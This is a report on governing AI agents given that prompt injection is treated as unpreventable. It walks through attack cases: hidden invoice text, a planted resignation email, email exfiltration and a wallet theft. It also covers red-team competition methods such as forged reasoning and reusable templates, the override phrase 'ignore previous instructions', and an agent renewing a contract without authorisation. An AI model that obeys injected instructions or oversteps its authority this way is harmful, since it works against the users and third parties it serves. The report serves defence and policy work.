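# Governance of AI agents when prompt injection cannot be prevented

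## What prompt injection is and who is involved when an agent is hijacked

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes an instruction into something the model will read, and the model follows it against the wishes of the person or organisation the software is working for. When the software is a chatbot, the damage is usually a bad answer. In an AI agent, the model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs, so the damage can be a payment, a deleted file or a leaked contract. Programmers have had a name for the attack since 2022. Security agencies and AI companies now doubt that anyone will ever be able to prevent it completely, so it now also concerns regulators, courts and insurers.

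### How an agent works

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a programmer supplies tools, which are functions that send an email, run code, look up a record or make a payment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the cycle in its documentation page *How tool use works*. The application sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as an email's recipient, subject and text. The application's own code then runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model either requests another tool or gives its final answer. For a task like clearing an inbox, this loop may run dozens of times with nobody watching.

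Ordinary software carries out every action the model requests, so whoever runs that software could in principle block the action. Sometimes this is the model's developer rather than the company using the agent. Anthropic, for example, runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, where the model can search, read the results and search again before the customer's application receives anything.

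How much an agent can do depends mostly on its tools. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, distinguishes an agent that can only read a database from one that can also change it. A computer-use agent, whose main tool is a browser or a whole desktop, has the widest range. It can do whatever a person could do at that screen, without anyone defining each action beforehand. The framework separately considers autonomy, meaning how far the agent decides for itself when and how to act. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how often a person steps in.

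Many agents also have a memory, which stores text from earlier sessions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading AI developers), warns that a planted instruction can enter this memory and resurface in later tasks, long after its source is gone.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because the model receives the standing instructions from whoever built the agent, the user's request, the web page the agent has just opened and its own earlier reasoning as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. To separate these parts, developers put tags around each one and train the model to give them different authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended scheme, in which standing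 instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model may use a tool's output as information but must never follow instructions in it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that databases separate commands from data more firmly than language models do. SQL injection, an older attack, smuggles commands into a database through an input such as the name field of a web form. Programmers can stop it by passing the command and the contents of the field separately, so that the database engine cannot execute the contents. A language model has no second channel. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and the tags are only a hint within that sequence.

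Ye and colleagues tested how strongly tags influence a model's internal sense of where text came from. They trained small classifiers to identify a passage's tag from the model's internal activity. The same training passages appeared under every tag, so the classifiers could learn only the tags' effects. When the researchers then put text that sounded like a user's message under the tool tag, the classifiers still mostly identified it as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked in 2% of the cases where this confusion was lowest and 70% of those where it was highest.

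That correlation could have another cause, but a companion experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers planted forged passages of reasoning written in the model's own style, which succeeded in 61% of attempts. When another model reworded the forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%. Models seem to judge who is speaking largely by writing style, which the attacker controls.

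### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction himself. This can matter even inside a company, because the agent may have more access than the user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber agencies of five countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to files across the company's devices. An insider without that access asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

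In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will fetch, without interacting with the agent directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and tested it on several systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and text hidden from the user on that page was enough to steer it. The researchers listed other routes: pages pushed up the search rankings, shared program code, images, emails, and snippets that the user copies from a website and pastes into the chat. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden line telling a recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

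All of this is untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that was created by someone with no authority to instruct it. "Untrusted" describes where the content came from, so even an honest supplier's invoice qualifies.

Vendors vary in how they use the terms "direct" and "indirect" prompt injection. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, for instance, uses "direct" for an email that tries to make an agent act and "indirect" for hidden text that tries to get a malicious email past a filter. This report follows the more common usage, in which both are indirect.

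Indirect injection raises the harder governance questions, since the attacker needs no account with anyone and the user may have done nothing careless. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) demonstrates an attack on the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type as the user would. The attack starts with an email planted in the user's inbox, which contains an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent finds the planted email, treats the instruction as authoritative and sends the resignation instead of writing the reply.

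Another language model devised that attack. OpenAI had trained it to hunt for injections by rewarding it when they worked. The model could test each draft on a simulation of the agent and study the agent's reasoning before revising. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often they would succeed. OpenAI also used the attack to strengthen the agent's defences. The demonstration does show that a user can make an ordinary, clearly worded request and get an outcome that somebody else chose.

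Other products have had the same weakness. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an email assistant that, when asked to summarise recent mail, obeyed one planted message and sent content from dozens of others, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's Google form. The assistant did this without having to send an email. It could load images from Google's documents site, and a request for an "image" there could carry the stolen text into the form, which stored it. Superhuman has since fixed the fault.

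According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, an attacker used a Morse code message on the social network X in May 2026 to get two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 out of a wallet. The case is closer to direct injection because the attacker addressed the agents himself, but the attack relied on the agents' access.

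### The confused deputy

Computer security has long called this pattern the "confused deputy" problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could choose a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and, by chance, Tymshare's billing records. One customer gave the compiler the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging notes overwrote the billing records.

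The customer presumably had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to indicate whether it was writing on the customer's authority or its own. Hardy's point is that the code was correct when written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission.

A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate access to carry out an attacker's instruction. The attacker does not have to steal a password. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who has compromised a minor tool connected to the agent gets it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent, which delays detection.

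Hardy's solution was for the compiler to present, each time it opened a file, a specific permission from whoever wanted the file written. It is much less clear how to do that inside a model that bases every decision on one mixed stream of input, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". To estimate the potential damage, he advises assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools.

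### An invented example: the invoice agent

In this example, which uses an invented company and invented figures, an agent handles the company's invoices. It reads suppliers' emails and has tools to change a supplier's bank details, schedule payments and send email. Each year it receives 240 poisoned emails, which carry an injected instruction. A single hijack could cost the company €400,000.

For example, an attacker might send an email that looks like a routine invoice but includes a line of white text on a white background giving a new account number for the supplier. An accounts clerk asks the agent to process the morning's invoices. The agent opens the email, and the model reads the hidden line with the rest of the text and requests the tool that changes bank details. The request is in the right form and the agent has permission, so the software carries it out. The supplier's money then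 goes to the attacker until somebody notices, and the same agent may well answer if the supplier emails to ask where the money is.

Real fraud is already close to this. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The attackers sent financial controllers fake invoices for about $88,000, with invisible text telling any email agent to forward the message and its attachment to what looked like the company's own accounts-payable address. When Sublime tested the trick on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another security firm, Barracuda, found similar emails, with a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions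 for the AI assistant.

Trent thinks such attacks are still experimental, but the fraud they build on is past that stage. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, describes a single campaign in August 2026 of more than a million emails, which pressed accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000 each time. Those emails were aimed at people. Nobody knows how many emails containing instructions for an agent a real company's agent would receive, so the figure of 240 is only illustrative.

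### Who controls what

Six parties have a part in the invoice hijack, and their powers over it differ a good deal.

| Party | In the invoice example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | How well the model resists injected instructions |
| Agent vendor | The company that built the model into an invoice product | The loop: standing instructions, available tools, checks before a tool runs, records of what happened |
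| Deployer | The company that pays the invoices | Whether an agent does this job at all, and which systems, data and permissions it gets |
| User | The accounts clerk | The request, and the answer to any confirmation the product asks for |
| Attacker | The writer of the poisoned email | The text of the email and, after a hijack, whatever the agent's tools can do |
| Injured third party | The unpaid supplier, or anyone whose data the agent sends out | Nothing in the agent |

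The boundaries between these roles vary from case to case. OpenAI both trains the model in Atlas and sells the browser, and a private person who uses Atlas on a personal email account is both user and deployer. The Frontier Model Forum also includes the makers of separate tools, and the shops and websites that agents deal with. It calls security a shared responsibility and says that the possible damage grows with the permissions a user grants. That is true, but the Forum is an association of developers, who have an interest in sharing responsibility. IMDA observes that having many contributors diffuses accountability, and asks organisations to settle in advance who answers for what.

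In the invoice case, the supplier goes unpaid even though it had no say in how the agent was built or used. The model developer can make the model less likely to obey a hidden instruction, but probably does not know that this agent can change bank details. The company that gave the agent that power cannot retrain the model, and the clerk sees an ordinary invoice.

Suppose the agent ignores 99 of every 100 poisoned emails. With 240 such emails a year, the company should still expect an average of 2.4 hijacks a year, each with up to €400,000 at stake. A better model would lower that number, but the company could not plan on zero. If some hijacks are going to succeed, regulators, companies, courts and insurers need to decide what to require of an agent and which of the parties involved in a hijack should have to meet each requirement.

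## Why prompt injection is treated as impossible to rule out

Security agencies and AI companies treat prompt injection as unavoidable, though nobody has proved that it is. No known method prevents it in general, and there is good reason to expect that none will, at least for language models as companies build them now. How often attacks succeed is a separate question, and the reported rates changed a great deal during 2026.

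### The NCSC's argument

Unlike a database engine, a language model does not treat commands and values as different things, David C explains for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A parameterised query passes the two to the database separately, which stops even forms of SQL injection that nobody has invented yet. Developers have no equivalent fix for language models. David C concludes that it is "very possible" that developers will never prevent prompt injection as completely as they can SQL injection.

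Developers can tag the parts of a prompt and train the model to respect the tags, and they can scan incoming text for injections. David C thinks these defences make a hijack less likely but cannot rule it out. He is especially wary of filters for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can keep rewording the phrase. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Some risk will remain whatever defences they use, and an organisation that cannot tolerate it may have to do the job without a language model.

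He also worries about timing. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The defaults changed only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and he thinks a similar wave of attacks may follow.

### OpenAI's comparison with scams

OpenAI reached much the same view two weeks later, in its account of the planted resignation letter, but for a different reason. It said that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This comparison does not depend on how a model reads tokens. People can usually tell their employer's orders from a stranger's email, but scammers still fool them by adapting their tactics.

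Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could be deceived, as people are by scams. The attacker in the invoice example could drop the hidden command and write, in plain view, that the supplier has changed banks. This would not strictly be prompt injection, since the email gives no instruction, but the company would lose the same money. The database comparison hides this problem, because a parameterised query would also store the false account number.

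OpenAI wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", and even such colleagues are sometimes fooled. But a hundred employees will not all fall for one email, whereas the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it, as Anthropic warns in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that reports its tests of the model. Scale can also help the defence, because a developer can update every copy of an agent, which no employer can do with its staff. OpenAI, for example, retrained its browser agent against the attacks it had found and sent the new version to every Atlas user.

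### A missing guarantee

If David C's argument is right, no amount of testing or training can show that a general-purpose model will never follow a planted instruction. The argument doesn't establish how often a model will follow one, though, and a rate of one in three requires very different rules from a rate of one in a million.

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes, "We know that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case". A reader posting as A Nonny Bunny objected that the paper behind this statement concerns jailbreaks, in which the user persuades a model to break its own rules, and does not prove that prevention is impossible in general. The reader grants that it may always be possible to confuse models that read one undifferentiated stream of tokens, but thinks other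 architectures are possible.

The objection seems right, and it is a reason not to write "impossible" into a law. It changes little for a company choosing an agent today, because the models on sale read instructions and data as one stream. Developers can get firm guarantees for some tasks by building software around a model, but those guarantees come from limiting what the agent can do, and the model itself is as easy to confuse as before.

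### A public competition

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes to measure how often attacks work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people, competing for a share of $40,000, made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary job and let the participant write one piece of what the agent would read, such as a marketing email in an inbox.

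To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent both take a particular harmful action and leave no trace of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to check for urgent email. The planted text is an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks complete, so the user misses the deadline.

About 3% of attempts succeeded, 8,648 in all. This attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so every model failed at least sometimes. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

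These conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A criminal would have to guess at both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as real-world rates. They add that even a low rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside texts a day.

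Successful attacks kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. When the researchers replayed the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked against each of the other models. A single template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The most successful strategy was forged reasoning, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models use style to judge who is speaking.

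General ability gave models little protection. Their attack success rates correlated only weakly with their scores on a hard science test, and the correlation could be due to chance. This result doesn't support companies' hope that smarter models will also be safer. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more.

### The fall in Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's results show that the right training and safeguards can make prompt injection succeed much less often. Its main browser test places an agent in simulated websites containing attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Each attack is tried ten times, and a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that 31.5% of attempts had worked against the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 3.7% against Opus 5.

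Both figures are for the model without the protective software that Anthropic's products add. The strongest form of that software, auto mode, has two layers. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A classifier then examines each action the model requests and blocks the dangerous ones. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 worked in any of the 129 scenarios.

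The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in this test and in the later ones from September. All figures are for models that reason before acting. "Safeguards" means auto mode in the browser tests and the probes alone in the others.

| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, July (129 scenarios) | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Browser, July | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
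| Browser, July | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Browser, July | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Browser, September (110 scenarios) | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Browser, September | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Operating a desktop, September (14 scenarios) | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Operating a desktop, September | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September (40 scenarios) | Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% |
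| Coding, stronger attacker, September | Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% |

The result of zero successful attacks is due more to auto mode than to the new model. Nearly a third of the attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 by itself, but only one in 1,290 succeeded with auto mode on. Newer models are also not always safer. Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5.

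Gray Swan built a benchmark from successful attacks in its competitions, which allows comparison across companies. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the chance ranged from 20.0% to 43.9%. Gray Swan has since refreshed the benchmark, and in September Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, the best model from any other company scored 9.2%, and most of the rest scored between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these comparisons and has an interest in the results, although Gray Swan ran the September tests. Anthropic has since announced an upgrade in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September result for Fable 5.1 is for the previous version.

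### Is the problem nearly solved?

Some people drew that conclusion in July. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than any of its other scores. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, went further, but according to the article, the zero score holds only with auto mode.

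There is a good case for optimism. The attack success rate in the browser test fell by a factor of eight from one Opus model to the next, and auto mode reduced it to zero. Anthropic also points out that real attackers are worse off than its testers, because they do not know how the target has set up its agent and each failed attempt gives the target a chance to notice. A company might reasonably add that its accounts staff sometimes pay fake invoices too, so an agent that pays fewer of them would leave the company better off even without a guarantee against prompt injection.

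How strong this evidence is depends on the tests. A fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks. For the September browser test, red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them against newer models, so nobody had tried to adapt them to Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Results can change when the attacks are updated. On Gray Swan's updated benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 4.8% within 15 attempts, compared with 2.0% on the earlier version two months before. The new attacks are the more likely cause of the increase, though a change in how Anthropic served the model may have contributed.

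The coding tests use Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios against older Claude models. Shade then gets 200 attempts per scenario against the new models. In September, the existing version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. A stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.9% of attempts under the same conditions, and at least once in all 40 scenarios. The probes reduced its success rate to 18.2%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

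Anthropic describes this as a stress test with unrealistically generous conditions, and few criminals could rehearse on the exact tasks they mean to attack. But both tests used the same model, so the low figure depended heavily on the attacker being weak. Nasr and colleagues had warned of this problem more generally in 2025, when adaptive attackers, who change their attack in response to the defence, beat 12 published defences.

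It is also uncertain how much protection extra layers of defence add. Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode must defeat the probes and the action classifier independently. If two layers each let through 1% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 10,000 would pass both. The stronger Shade test offers a hint about a different pair of layers, the model and the probes. The probes cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 by four-fifths, but for Sonnet 5, which resisted much better by itself, they cut it only from 19.5% to 15.8%. A natural reading is that most attacks sophisticated enough to get past Sonnet 5 were also sophisticated enough to get past the probes. Anthropic did not report results for this test with auto mode's action classifier, which might have stopped more attacks.

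#### The model that actually answers

Many agents do not run on the most resistant model, even when the deployer has paid for it. Anthropic's products screen requests for dangerous cyber or biological content and send suspicious ones to an older model. In the stronger Shade test, Opus 4.8 took over about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. That is an impressive result for Fable 5.1, though the screening may have sent the most malicious texts to the older model. It makes no difference to the user which model was fooled. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

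Other deployers choose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Reflection compared its own open-weight model, Beam, with ten others. Every model faced the same planted message, which posed as the user and asked the model to do the attacker's task first. On the first of two test sets, the attack success rate was zero for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 3.1% for Beam, 32.5% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 43.4% for Inkling 1T. A deployer who picks an open-weight model by price or general ability could end up at either end of that range.

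Adding a short paragraph to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to treat tool results as data, cut the rate at which Inkling obeyed the planted message from 43.4% to 1.1%, and Beam's rate from 3.1% to 0.3%. Results were worse on the second test set, where GPT-OSS-120B still obeyed the message 11.6% of the time. Such a paragraph is clearly worth adding, but these tests used a single crude attack that was not designed to get around it. When Gray Swan used Shade to attack Beam, single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search found a successful attack for most scenarios.

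#### Attacks outside the laboratory

Few real attacks are on record. They include the theft from the Grok-linked wallet in May 2026 and the fake invoices with invisible instructions that Sublime Security caught in October. The theft shows that an attack can make money. The invoices show that fraudsters are trying the method on ordinary companies, but not that any agent obeyed the instructions. Nobody knows how many poisoned texts agents read in a year, so nobody can calculate how often real attacks succeed.

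Reported cases probably understate the number of hijacks. The competition required participants to hide what they had done, and they succeeded thousands of times. A user who receives a normal-looking summary has no reason to report anything. The agent's logs may show the extra action, but they are so long that Dziemian and colleagues doubt many people could find it.

The skill required for a good attack also offers little protection, because one skilled person can write attacks for many others to use. Of the competition's five most widely reusable templates, four each came from a single participant, and anyone who obtained one could have adapted it by changing a few words. Software can also devise attacks. OpenAI found that its automated attacker came up with strategies that its human testers had missed, and it expects the attacker to improve as the underlying models do. OpenAI has the advantage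 of seeing its agent's private reasoning, but outsiders can also use better models to write attacks.

So the optimists are right that defenses are improving, at least for the best-defended products, but they have not shown that a deployer can safely plan as if hijacks won't happen.

### What a small rate means over a year

A success rate per attempt can sound reassuring until the attempts add up. Suppose that each poisoned email hijacks the agent with probability *p*, and that the emails succeed or fail independently of each other. One email fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hijack is therefore

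1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The invoice agent receives 240 poisoned emails a year. If *p* is 0.5%, the best model's rate in the competition, the chance of at least one hijack in the year is 70%. If *p* is 0.1%, Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt on Gray Swan's September benchmark, the chance is 21%. To get the chance below 1%, the company would need an agent that is hijacked by no more than about one poisoned email in 24,000.

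Tests of the usual size cannot confirm a rate that low. Opus 5 with auto mode withstood all 1,290 attempts in the July browser test. Again assuming independence, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.23% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the invoice agent would still have a 43% chance of being hijacked within the year. The true rate may well be much lower, and emails from ordinary criminals may be much less effective than a professional's attacks, but the test cannot establish either.

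#### Why attempts are not independent

The formula gives a useful first estimate, but it wrongly assumes that attempts are independent. In the July benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have had a 38% chance of succeeding within 15 tries, but the measured figure was 20%. The gap was larger for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, in tests that VentureBeat reported from the model's February 2026 system card. When the agent was operating a desktop, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have given an attacker a 79% chance of success, and 200 would have made success practically certain. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

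Successful attacks cluster because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. In July's desktop tests, Shade's attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, and all the successes fell in one of the 14 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, they would probably have fallen in about nine scenarios.

Attack texts also differ widely in how often they work, which a single value of *p* hides. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model, although only around one in a hundred of all attempts on those models had succeeded. An attacker who can see results will drop the failures and repeat what works, so his success rate will rise over the year, though a deployer who notices the failed attempts can block him before that happens.

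Clustering makes the invoice company less likely to be hijacked in a given year, but a successful attack causes more hijacks. Suppose its 240 emails arrive as 12 campaigns of 20 identical messages, and each campaign has a 0.5% chance of working every time and otherwise never works. The chance of any hijack in the year then drops from 70% to about 6%, but the expected number of hijacks is still 1.2 because a successful campaign causes 20. The company could go years without trouble, conclude that its agent was safe, and then lose money on 20 invoices in a week. Other companies running the same agent would probably receive the same email, so they could easily have losses in the same week.

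## Deciding which tasks an agent may be given

Before a company chooses safeguards for an agent, it has to decide whether an agent should do the task at all. Some hijacks will succeed, so the company has to consider whether it could accept the result. A regulator can make this decision for a whole class of tasks, as the EU does with the risk classes in its AI Act. The rules that researchers, companies and governments have proposed mostly depend on what the agent can reach, so a company can apply them without knowing the attack success rate. They lead to quite different decisions for the invoice agent.

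### The lethal trifecta

The simplest rule, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* by Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", is to avoid giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out all at once. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because he must plant an instruction in something the agent reads, and the agent must then be able to reach the data and send it to him.

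Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found this weakness since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. One was GitHub's official connector, which lets agents work with code stored on its site. The connector could read bug reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish proposed changes, so a malicious bug report could get an agent to publish private code. Vendors fixed almost all of these products promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, which suggests that removing one element works. But a vendor can do this only inside its own product. A user who connects one maker's email tool to another maker's database tool can recreate the combination without either maker knowing.

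The invoice agent has all three elements, since it reads suppliers' emails, sees their bank details and can send email. If the company took away the email tool, a hijacked agent could no longer forward that data to an attacker. The agent could still change a supplier's account number, and the company would lose €400,000 without any data leaving. Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the trifecta covers only the theft of data.

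### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) fills the gap by adding harmful changes to the list. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

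To "change state" means to alter something outside the conversation, such as a file or a payment record. Some tasks need all three properties and cannot be split into separate sessions, where the model would no longer see text from earlier ones. For these tasks, Meta wants the agent to be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

Meta describes three ways to restrict an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, run in a test environment with no real data, or read all messages but send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

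The invoice agent has all three properties. Treating known senders as trusted would do little to protect it, because an attacker who breaks into a supplier's mailbox can write from a trusted address. An agent without access to the finance system could still read and summarise invoices, and one that had access but couldn't change anything could look up the supplier's record and prepare a payment for the clerk to enter. Both versions would save work, but neither would do everything the company wanted. To keep all three properties, the company would need someone to approve the agent's actions, and its security would then depend on how carefully that person reviews them.

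Splitting the job into two sessions is more promising. One session could read the email and copy the supplier's name, the amount and the account number into a form, and a second could make the payment without seeing the email. A form with no room for other text would block the hidden instruction but still pass on the attacker's account number. Meta allows an agent to switch between permitted combinations as long as the switch breaks the path from untrusted input to harmful action, and a form that carries an unchecked account number does not break that path.

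Willison called the rule the best practical advice available, but in a later addition to *New prompt injection papers* he objected that Meta's diagram labelled as "safe" an agent that processes untrusted input and can change state. Such an agent can do harm even without access to private data. Meta's definitions partly resolve this problem because they count access to any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent of this kind that can damage something important has all three properties. But it can be difficult to decide what is sensitive, and a company that regards its supplier list as routine office data could wrongly conclude that the invoice agent complies. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and warns that a compliant design can still fail if a user blindly clicks through a warning.

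### Access that falls to the author's level

David C of the NCSC recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its access should drop to what that person has. The rule came from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, and it resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

A supplier can submit an invoice, ask when it will be paid and request a change to its bank details, but cannot make that change itself. Once the invoice agent had opened the supplier's email, it could therefore only record the invoice and pass on the request. The attacker would gain nothing from the white text that he could not have asked for openly. Here the rule is more useful than Meta's because it specifies which actions the agent can keep.

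Limiting an agent to the access shared by everyone whose text it has read is very restrictive when it reads several people's messages together. An agent that had opened emails from 50 suppliers could not even look up one supplier's invoice, because the other suppliers have no access to it. The company would have to handle each email in a separate session. It would also need to know who really wrote each text, which is hard when senders forge addresses and quote other people. A general email assistant would be even more restricted, with only the access a stranger has. The limit would have stopped the agent in OpenAI's demonstration from sending the planted resignation letter, but it would also have stopped the agent from sending the out-of-office reply after opening the email that planted the letter.

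### Doing the job without a language model

David C advises organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk not to use a language model for the job. The invoice company might be in that position, because an attacker who controlled the agent's tools would have no reason to stop at one supplier and could redirect every payment until somebody noticed. If that would bankrupt the company, a low attack success rate does little to reassure.

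OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, compares three ways a company can process invoices. An employee notices unusual details and asks a colleague. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent can cope with incomplete information, but may carry on where the other two would stop. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and price may be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter into a contract. No attacker is involved, so better resistance to prompt injection would not prevent this.

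A company can also divide the work between a language model and ordinary software. For example, the model can read invoices in many different layouts, while the software matches the amount to a purchase order and pays the account already on file. The model then never needs permission to change that account.

### The joint guidance of six agencies

The most cautious official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), published on 1 May jointly with the American agencies CISA and the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive process could be simplified or abolished instead of being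 given to an agent. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, also advises using agents only for low-risk tasks.

Prompt injection is only part of the agencies' reasoning. They describe five groups of risks, which arise from excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, links between components, and unclear accountability. Most of these problems would remain even if a model never obeyed a planted instruction. In one scenario, a customer-support system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling add-on uses those old permissions to reach account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. In another, several agents jointly approve a payment by mistake, and nobody can work out which decision caused the error.

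The agencies' recommendations follow an agent from design to daily use:

- **Design:** Developers should give each agent its own identity, use several layers of protection and build in points where a person can intervene. An agent approved for low-risk work should have no way to move into riskier work by itself.
- **Development:** Developers and vendors should test agents against simulated attacks and vet components from other suppliers.
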